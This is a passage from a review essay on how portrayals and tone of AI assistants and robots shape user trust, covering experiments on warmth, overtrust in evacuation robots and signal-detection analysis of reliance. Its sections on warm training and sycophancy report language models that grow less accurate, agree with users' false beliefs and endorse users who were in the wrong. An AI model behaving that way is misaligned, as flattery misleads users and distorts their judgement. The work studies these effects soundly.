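A separate group of people had rated the metaphors for warmth and competence in advance. The table gives the average ratings in the main experiment, on scales from 1 to 5. A dash means the researchers found no main effect.

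| Rating | Low competence | High competence | Low warmth | High warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 | – | – |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 | – | – |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 | – | – |
| Desire to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 | 3.85 | 4.23 |

The competence results favour a contrast effect. People told that the bot was like a toddler or a teenager expected less of it, but then rated it as more usable and were more willing to keep using it than people told it was highly competent. Khadpe and colleagues' interpretation is that people are less forgiving of a supposedly expert system. However, average usability ratings rose after the chat even in the high-competence group, so the bot also exceeded the typical participant's expectations in that group, though by a smaller margin.

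The follow-up compared five metaphors of increasing competence, all of them fairly warm. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional, but the metaphors in between did not differ significantly from one another or from the professional. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the toddler metaphor. People may be especially indulgent towards anything introduced as a toddler, and not only because they expect little of it.

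Warmth is closer to motive, and its effects were mixed. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a bot they had been led to think was warm. They also wrote more to it (101 words on average, against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with it. Khadpe and colleagues take this as partial support for assimilation. But warmth had no main effect on usability or intention to adopt, and the difference in perceived warmth mostly disappeared. Before the chat, the high-warmth group expected a warmth of 3.53 and the low-warmth group 2.71. Afterwards they rated it 3.64 and 3.50, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

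This is some of the best evidence that descriptions of character matter less once people have something else to judge by. The workers were told to send emotionally neutral replies, and participants formed nearly the same impression of the bot's warmth after one short conversation. However, none of the metaphors fully framed the bot as a guardian or a villain. Comparing it to a shrewd executive might suggest that it puts profit first, but would not warn people that it might deceive them.

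Before people have used a system, they have little besides its description to judge it by. Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people how likely they would be to try a bot they had not talked to. The average rating was 2.95 for competent metaphors and 1.50 for incompetent ones, and warmer metaphors also scored higher. A company that compared its assistant to a toddler might therefore attract few users, even if those users were very satisfied.

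### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, found that people often follow a robot they have just seen fail, which we would not expect if performance outweighed description. Each of 26 participants followed a robot through a building in an ordinary guidance task, and half of them saw it guide badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 followed the robot.

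Only 13 of these people had seen the robot guide badly, so the true share who would refuse to follow it in that situation could be as high as about a quarter. Even so, the participants' failure to learn from the robot's performance is striking. In small follow-up studies, the researchers made the robot's failures more obvious. According to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*, the project had 42 volunteers in all, and people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. When it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave by the way they had come in.

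The only way Robinette and colleagues found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some people followed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The article also lists less worrying explanations for following the robot. Participants may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment.

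Later work supports the basic finding that people follow robots in staged emergencies. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) had a remotely controlled robot lead 14 people to a room to read an article. After four minutes they triggered the smoke alarms, and the robot headed for an unfamiliar exit that was farther away than the one participants had entered through. Twelve of the 14 followed it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that when researchers repeated a physical experiment of this kind in virtual reality, the exit choices closely matched. But neither paper describes the robot making mistakes beforehand, so they don't replicate the more surprising half of Robinette's result.

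Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot gets lost twice before a simulated shooting begins. The robot first encourages participants to explore on their own and tells them they can use any exit, so that they don't follow it just because they think they have to. The paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

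The evacuation experiments mainly show that prior expectations can outweigh observed performance. Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, told CBS News that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they do and never make mistakes. The experiments don't show that description is irrelevant, because the researchers called the robot an "Emergency Guide Robot", a name that implies a protective purpose and so acts as a mild guardian framing. Because every participant met a robot in this role, the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from a general faith in robots or from the pressure of the alarm.

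The pressure of an emergency probably affects whether people follow a faulty robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering its performance. In the same group's earlier virtual studies, participants faced no direct harm and did not follow a faulty robot, according to *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021).

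Ullrich and colleagues' own experiment gave people much longer to learn. It asked 110 participants to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they could take a trip or give it up to drive to a village and check on the feeding. Some saw a demonstration of the robot's skill or read other people's reports about it, but these had little or only temporary effect compared with participants' own experience. As the robot kept feeding the cat, trust rose quickly and people checked less often. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days running, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the trips.

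This is what one would expect if performance outweighs description, at least for descriptions of how well a machine works. It also shows that relying on experience doesn't guarantee good calibration, since participants who had learned accurately from three good weeks were still unprepared for the fourth.

### Stated limitations and stated aims

A robot can also describe itself. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor to a laboratory. The robot could not press the lift buttons and had to ask the visitor to press them. Depending on the version, it mentioned its limitations ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), explained its aim ("to call the lift"), did both, or did neither.

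Participants who heard about the limitations liked the robot much more (*d* = 0.77) and were somewhat more willing to use it (4.57 versus 4.26 on a seven-point scale). Participants who heard about its aims liked it slightly more (*d* = 0.28) but were not significantly more willing to use it. Neither kind of statement changed trust ratings.

The experiment measured less than the title implies. Participants had no chance to help the robot, and the study measured their willingness to use one, including whether it seemed fun. The statements about limitations were also chattier. One of them, "good thing you're here to do that for me", flatters the listener as well as admitting a weakness. Cameron and colleagues' analysis suggests that liking accounted for the greater willingness to use the robot, so its charm may have mattered more than its openness about its limitations.

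The aims also differed from the kind of motives that villain and guardian framings portray. "To call the lift" explains why someone should press a button, but it doesn't indicate whether the robot cares about that person. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that portrayed motives don't matter. It fits better with Khadpe and colleagues' finding that a system can benefit from a modest description of its ability.

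### When users can't see the results

People who think motives matter can reply that performance is bound to matter more in short tasks with visible results. Khadpe and colleagues' participants could see whether the bot had found flights and a hotel that met their requirements, so they had little need to ask what sort of character it was. Someone who takes advice about stress, or about a legal dispute that will last two years, cannot check the advice in this way.

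A simple model of learning shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a user gives a description as much weight as ten answers she has checked herself:

estimated accuracy = (10 × described accuracy + right answers seen) / (10 + answers checked)

One user has heard that an assistant is right 90% of the time and another has heard 50%, so their estimates start 40 percentage points apart. If both then check the same answers, the gap shrinks to 20 points after ten answers and 4 points after ninety, however accurate the assistant is. If they can't check any answers, the gap stays at 40 points.

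Claims about motives may lose their influence even more slowly than claims about accuracy. An assistant that means well and one that is waiting to exploit the user could give equally good answers for months, so the answers would do little to show her which one she has. The feeding robot had no bad intentions, but its record was misleading in the same way, because three weeks of success gave no indication of how it would perform in the fourth.

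Some existing results fit this reply. Participants in the MIT experiment could not check the chatbot's mental-health advice. Xie and colleagues' participants used their beliefs about a drone's intentions in tasks with hidden results, although those beliefs came from watching the drone and not from a description.

The reply works less well against the other experiments. Kloft and colleagues' participants were optimistic before they began the scored trials, so visible results can't explain why they discounted the negative description. Half of Robinette's participants had seen the robot's poor results and followed it anyway. In both cases the competing influence was people's existing beliefs about machines, which hiding the results would not weaken.

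A direct test would describe the same assistant to different groups as caring, neutral or malicious, and tell only half of each group which of its answers were right. If the reply is correct, the descriptions should keep affecting which advice people accept when they aren't told, but that effect should fade when they are. None of these experiments varied both the description and the feedback.

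## The view that a friendly portrayal is the greater risk

Users can keep an undeservedly good impression of an AI for a long time if they never learn which of its answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which participants relied more on better assistants only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

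One reason to worry more about guardian framings than villain framings is that misplaced trust is harder to correct than misplaced doubt. A user who doubts a right answer and looks it up loses a few minutes but learns that it was right, whereas one who accepts a wrong answer without checking doesn't learn that it was wrong. Doubt can also go uncorrected, though, if it makes someone give up on AI altogether.

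People also seem to believe kind descriptions more readily. Participants in the MIT experiment believed the caring description about twice as often as the manipulative one. Outside the laboratory, people probably encounter kind portrayals far more often, because friendliness helps sell products. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, attribute the human-like design of chatbots to competition for users' attention and market share. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, left a hostile chatbot out of their experiment on flattery partly because companies design their chatbots to avoid hostility. Guardian framings could therefore do more damage in total, even if a villain framing did more damage to each user who encountered one.

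It is hard to say whether a friendly or a hostile portrayal does more damage per user, because the main experiments on warmth compare a friendly chatbot with a neutral one. They can show whether friendliness leads people to accept wrong answers, but not whether hostility would have led them to reject a larger number of right answers.

### Warm answers and fact-checking

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot when the answers are easy to check. Each of its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, both built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave wrong answers to three of the questions, which the researchers chose at random, and right answers to the other three.

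Each question had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the correct answer to one was bottlenose dolphins, the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. When the chatbot was wrong, it named Asian elephants, whose later success became more famous. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories of what they had checked.

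The table gives the effect of the warm version compared with the neutral one. The paper reports effects in log-odds, and the third column converts them into multiples of the odds.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | +0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | +0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
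| Answered correctly, all questions | +0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

The first row is the main evidence that warmth increases overreliance. Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one about two-thirds of the time. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from almost no effect to roughly a fourfold increase in the odds.

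The paper stresses that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the effect for right answers was nearly as large and just missed significance at the usual .05 threshold. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree in general, which would not mean it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming detectably less accurate. Some of the extra agreement may have come from people who would have been wrong anyway, since each question had four options and a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong ones.

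The experiment gives little support to the idea that a warm chatbot makes people check its answers less. Participants with the warm chatbot were not detectably less likely to visit ordinary websites (*p* = .502) or other AI tools (*p* = .751). Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but visiting more ordinary websites was not linked to greater accuracy. The paper suggests that participants often stopped looking once a single source matched the chatbot.

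General trust in chatbots had clearer effects than warmth. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right (0.54 in log-odds per standard deviation of trust) and less accurate when it was wrong (−0.37). The two effects roughly cancelled out because the chatbot was wrong half the time. With a more reliable chatbot, the trusting participants would probably have been more accurate overall. They were also much less likely to consult outside sources.

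A guardian framing might therefore make people check less by gradually raising their trust in chatbots in general. A test of six questions in one sitting couldn't show such a gradual change. The researchers also measured general trust after the task and controlled for it, so their estimates exclude any effect warmth had by raising that trust.

The argument depends on warmth affecting users without their noticing. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone, four of them as a reason for doubt. Warmth may have influenced the others without their noticing, or its influence may have been too weak to mention. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm version. The experiment therefore compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, and a cold one might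 have produced a bigger contrast.

### Warm advice against expert opinion

The same team found no such effect in a second, larger experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they decided again.

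The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In the warm versions it added greetings, praise and emojis. In some versions it also explained its points in terms of the participant's work or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization.

Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth (*p* = .607) nor contextualization detectably changed this. Warmth alone reduced the shift in confidence away from the experts by about 7 points, the opposite of the effect the argument predicts. Contextualization alone had a similar effect, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one.

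Yazan and colleagues also found that trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it, while emotional trust did not. People who rated their own AI literacy highly followed the assistant more, and agreeable people followed it less. The link with trust in competence is only suggestive, because participants reported their trust after deciding. Someone who has just sided with an assistant may call it competent to justify the choice.

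The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- The first used factual questions with right answers, and participants could look them up. The second asked for a judgement about an invented city, with no right answer and nothing at stake.
- The first counted how often people's answers matched the chatbot's, including cases in which they would have chosen the same answer anyway. The second recorded a decision before and after the advice, so it could count people who changed sides.
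- The first gave each person three wrong answers to accept or reject. The second recorded one yes-or-no decision per person after the conversation, which makes a modest effect harder to detect.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain and care about being right. In the fictional scenario, a wrong decision had no consequences for participants. The first estimate was so imprecise that the results also fit a small effect in both experiments. Under either explanation, a large effect of tone on reliance is not well established. The second task had no right answer, so following the assistant there was reliance but can't be called overreliance.

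If people's reliance on an AI depends mainly on how competent they think it is, a guardian framing will increase reliance mainly when people infer ability from goodwill. Participants in the MIT experiment made that inference when they were told the chatbot was caring. A friendly manner seems less likely to prompt it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries versions of GPT-4o that differed in how human-like they were. The most human-like version had a name and a human icon, wrote informally and showed empathy and warmth. People rated it as more human-like than the plainest version, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent.

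Human-like features did not consistently raise people's trust in the chatbot, either on questionnaires or in a game with real money. They raised trust in some countries and seemed to lower it in others, so designers can't count on them to make a chatbot more trusted.

### When friendliness arouses suspicion

Some forms of friendliness lower trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) had people rate simulated chatbots that behaved like companions. When a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, people liked it less, felt less emotional trust in it, and trusted its competence less. But they were judging simulations, and someone who has confided in a companion app for months might welcome the same claim.

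Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Moving towards the user's opinion made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and raised trust.

Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal at face value but suspect a strategy when they see several together. This would also help explain why the plain assistant in the flood-barrier experiment was so persuasive. Users may be more wary of an assistant overtly presented as a guardian than of one that quietly agrees with them.

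This experiment is a problem for the view that a friendly portrayal is the greater risk. The neutral chatbot did not have a friendly manner, but it still gained trust by telling people what they already thought. The risk came from what it said about self-driving cars, and its tone mattered because it affected how believable its agreement was.

### Training a model to be warm

Portraying a model as warm doesn't change its answers, so any additional harm comes from users accepting more of the same errors. Training a model to be warm can change the answers themselves, so the model may also make more errors. The two cases need different evidence, because an experiment that holds the answers fixed can't detect a decline in their quality.

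*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examines the second case. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models, all released in 2024, on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

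Training the models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models had been wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The gap between the warm and original models grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, and to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it's a hoax, but a warmer one might start by calling coughing "an interesting response".

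Any further training could have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models. Warm training therefore seems to have made the models less willing to contradict the user or state an unwelcome fact, rather than less capable in general. One possible cause is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and the models learned that association from human writing.

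These results describe models and don't include any measure of what users accept. To see how the two harms could combine, one can count the errors that reach a user's decisions:

wrong answers accepted = questions asked × error rate × overreliance rate

Suppose a user asks 100 questions, the assistant gets 20 wrong, and she accepts half of the wrong answers, so she ends up with 10 errors. If a warm tone leads her to accept 67% of the wrong answers, as the estimate from *The Decision to Verify* implies, she ends up with about 13. If warm training instead raises the assistant's error rate by 7.4 percentage points and she still accepts half of the wrong answers, she ends up with about 14. With both changes, she ends up with about 18. These figures are only illustrative, since they combine different models and tasks, but they show that a company could do more harm by training for warmth than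 an experiment on tone alone would suggest.

In practice, a model's portrayal isn't always separate from its conduct. Besides training a model to be warm, a developer can put an instruction such as "be warm and friendly" in front of every conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions could also reduce accuracy, though the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. So a persona that a company writes for a model can change how the model behaves as well as how users see it. A sentence that only the user reads is closer to portrayal alone, although a language model can still respond to the change in the user's tone.

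### Agreement, trust and dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

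In one of their experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply in which an AI either approved of what they had done or said they were at fault. The reply's style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Those who read an approving reply felt about 62% more in the right and were about 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Style made no significant difference to either measure.

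Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The effects were smaller but in the same direction, at 25% and 10%. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, with no neutral version. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people feel more guilty than an impartial adviser would have.

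In both experiments, people trusted the approving AI more. They rated its ability and morality 6% to 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to keep their models sycophantic, because the agreement that distorts users' judgement also brings them back. But their measure of dependence is the intention people stated after one session. It doesn't show that users of a sycophantic model come to need it, or that they stop asking their friends.

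In a third experiment with 801 people, the researchers varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. This suggests that lowering trust with a warning label may not be enough to reduce a sycophantic model's influence. Users also may not notice that the AI is agreeing with them, as many participants described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair".

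Users sometimes lose trust in a sycophantic model. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 participants in which one group used a model that agreed with their factual mistakes. That group relied on the model in only 58% of cases and trusted it less after the task than before. False facts are probably easier to catch than undeserved approval, because a user can look up a date but can't look up whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding.

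Together with the flood-barrier experiment, these results favour a narrower version of the argument. When a model agrees with users and they can't easily check whether it is right, the agreement affects their judgement more than a warm tone does, and this effect is better established. A guardian portrayal would then be most dangerous when developers try to match it by training the model never to upset anyone.

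### Where warmth could help

Warmth might also help, because people reject a lot of useful advice. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* often rejected right answers when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, and they misjudged its limits so badly that their overall accuracy fell. If warmth makes people more willing to agree in general, it should reduce this underreliance as well as increase overreliance.

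Whether warmth does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is right. User B in the earlier invented example, who had heard that an assistant was a villain, accepted 56 of its 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. If warmth had the two effects shown in the table, B would accept about 9 more right answers and about 4 more wrong ones. That would help overall unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the assistant were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, B would accept about 6 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones, which would do more harm than good even if the two errors were equally harmful.

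So the case for warmth is strongest when a reliable assistant has users who are too suspicious of it, and when mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. It is weakest for medical or legal questions that the assistant often gets wrong. The calculation also depends on the effect for right answers, which was not quite statistically significant, and on the assumption that warmth affects suspicious users as much as anyone else.

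That last assumption could easily be false. A person who distrusts chatbots may find a cheerful one reassuring, or may see the cheerfulness as a sales technique. Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more willing to try a chatbot when its description suggested warmth, which is some evidence for the first possibility. But people who try a chatbot may still not accept its good advice.

Knowledge about chatbots may be a more selective remedy. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (0.41 in log-odds, *p* = .012) and not detectably less accurate when it was right. Warmth had no such selective effect. In the flood-barrier experiment, however, people who rated their own AI literacy highly followed the assistant more often. Both experiments relied on self-ratings, which may partly reflect confidence, and only *The Decision to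 Verify* could show whether following the chatbot was a mistake.

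## Whether suspicion improves judgement or only reduces use

A villain framing protects users only if it makes them reject wrong answers without also rejecting too many right ones. In the earlier invented example, user B, who had heard that the assistant was a villain, accepted half as many wrong answers as user A, but also 20 fewer right ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, and it can show whether B judged the answers better or just accepted fewer of them.

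### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some of them look doubtful and some wrong answers look convincing. The user accepts any answer that makes a good enough impression. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to AI advice by counting an accepted right answer as a hit and an accepted wrong answer as a false alarm. Two numbers then describe the user:

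d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

Discrimination, d′, is the difference between how convincing right and wrong answers seem to a person on average. It is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is how convincing an answer must seem before the person accepts it, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. It is negative for someone who accepts answers readily and positive for someone who is hard to convince.

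For user A, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(80%) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.80 and c is −1.24. The table adds a third invented user, C, who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| | User A (guardian framing) | User B (villain framing) | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
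| Correct final answers out of 100 | 80.8 | 77.6 | 85.2 |

A and B are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The villain label only made B harder to convince. C accepts even fewer wrong answers than B but still accepts most of the right ones.

The last row assumes that users who reject an answer work out their own, which is right 60% of the time and may match the AI's. User A accepts 76 right answers and gets 60% of the 8 questions right where they rejected the AI's answer, for a total of 80.8. Berger and colleagues' formula for accuracy with AI advice gives the same totals. User B gets fewer correct answers than the 80 that someone would get by accepting everything unread.

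B does better than A only if their own answers are right more than about 71% of the time, because 76 + 8*p* equals 56 + 36*p* when *p* is 0.71. If the assistant were right on only half the questions, that threshold would fall to about 38%. Suspicion can therefore improve results without improving anyone's judgement, if the user is good at the task or the assistant is bad at it. But people often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, in which case their own accuracy is likely to be low.

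For someone with A's discrimination and 60% accuracy of their own, the best threshold is about −1.22, almost exactly where A's already is. Even that threshold gains less than one correct answer in 100 over accepting everything, so changing the threshold can't help such a user much. The best threshold would be stricter if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

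A vague villain label gives no information about which answers are wrong, so it can improve discrimination only by changing what the user does. Suppose user A responds to the label by checking every second answer against a reliable source and treats the others as before. User A would then accept 78 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a d′ of about 2.2. Accepting 8 of the 20 wrong answers is an overreliance rate of 40%, the same as user B's, so counting only accepted wrong answers would not distinguish a user who checks from one who simply refuses more.

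### When trust rises and falls

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured how people's reliance on an AI changed as their trust in it rose and fell. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

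The trust ratings predicted what people did on the next problem when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In the fact-checking experiment with the warm chatbot, trusting participants also did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

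These percentages suggest that distrustful doctors had a higher threshold for accepting advice but were no better at telling good advice from bad. d′, a measure of that ability, is about 0.9 in each case if both pairs of percentages describe the same low-trust and high-trust moments, which is only roughly true. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as a run of hard cases, could have affected both trust and reliance.

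Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI adjust its explanations to the user's trust. When trust fell below 5, it gave reasons for its recommendation, and when trust rose above 8, it gave reasons the recommendation might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance at low-trust moments by 13% to 31%, and the counter-arguments reduced overreliance at high-trust moments by 10% to 23%. Accuracy at those moments improved by 8% to 20%. Giving reasons all the time worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

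Making high-trust users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance on the science questions. When trust was low, a message claiming that the AI was thinking had little effect.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people in each group. When trust was very low or very high, the underreliance and overreliance rates added up to 83.5% without the intervention and 68.2% with it. Subtracting each sum from 100% gives the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice, which grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, and a change in how readily they accepted advice would probably not explain this on its own.

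The counter-arguments may have helped partly because they indicated which of the model's answers were uncertain. The model attempted each question ten times, and a counter-argument was available only if at least one attempt had reached a different answer. A villain label doesn't give users this information, because it stays the same however uncertain the answer is.

The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would do in ordinary use. The researchers could not infer trust from the interactions alone accurately enough to identify moments when it was low or high.

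### People who are already hard to convince

Whether a stricter threshold would help also depends on how strict people already are. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and reluctant to switch.

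Their reluctance lowered accuracy because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That is a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than before, but accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher across the datasets. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. A villain framing would have made people accept the AI's answers less often.

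Many of these systems were classifiers rather than chatbots, and people who have committed to an answer may be unusually unwilling to give it up. Someone who asks a chatbot a question without an answer in mind could be much easier to convince.

### Low trust and the use of evidence

If suspicion leads to checking, distrustful users should look at more evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a true-or-false verdict from the language model Qwen2.5 14B. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence behind the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

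People who trusted the AI less said more often that they had based their decisions on the evidence (a correlation with trust of −.29) and less often that they had used the AI's explanations (.26). Both relationships are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. The researchers measured trust after the task, so trust could have affected how people made their decisions, or the reverse. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

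Warren and colleagues did not report whether distrustful people were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Overall, participants used 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.0. Distrust could have been associated with better discrimination, a stricter threshold for using verdicts, or both.

Of the participants who saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations written by the AI. Yet d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, so opening more documents did not go with better discrimination. This comparison is only suggestive, because the explanations often summarised the evidence, and people who read them may have needed the documents less.

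### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

Several experiments gave some participants a warning and recorded responses to right and wrong advice separately. None of the warnings described the AI as having bad motives, but they are the closest available substitute for a villain framing.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried to induce distrust directly. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had students read about ChatGPT's limitations. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, accompanied GPT-4o's advice with a reminder to verify it. The d′ and c values in the table are approximate because they come from each group's overall percentages.

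| Experiment and condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau: neutral instruction | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| Peters and Scharlau: told to stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| Puppart and Aru: general text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Puppart and Aru: text on limitations | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions: no reminder | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
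| Bo and colleagues, logic questions: reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Bo and colleagues, estimation: no reminder | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Bo and colleagues, estimation: reminder | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

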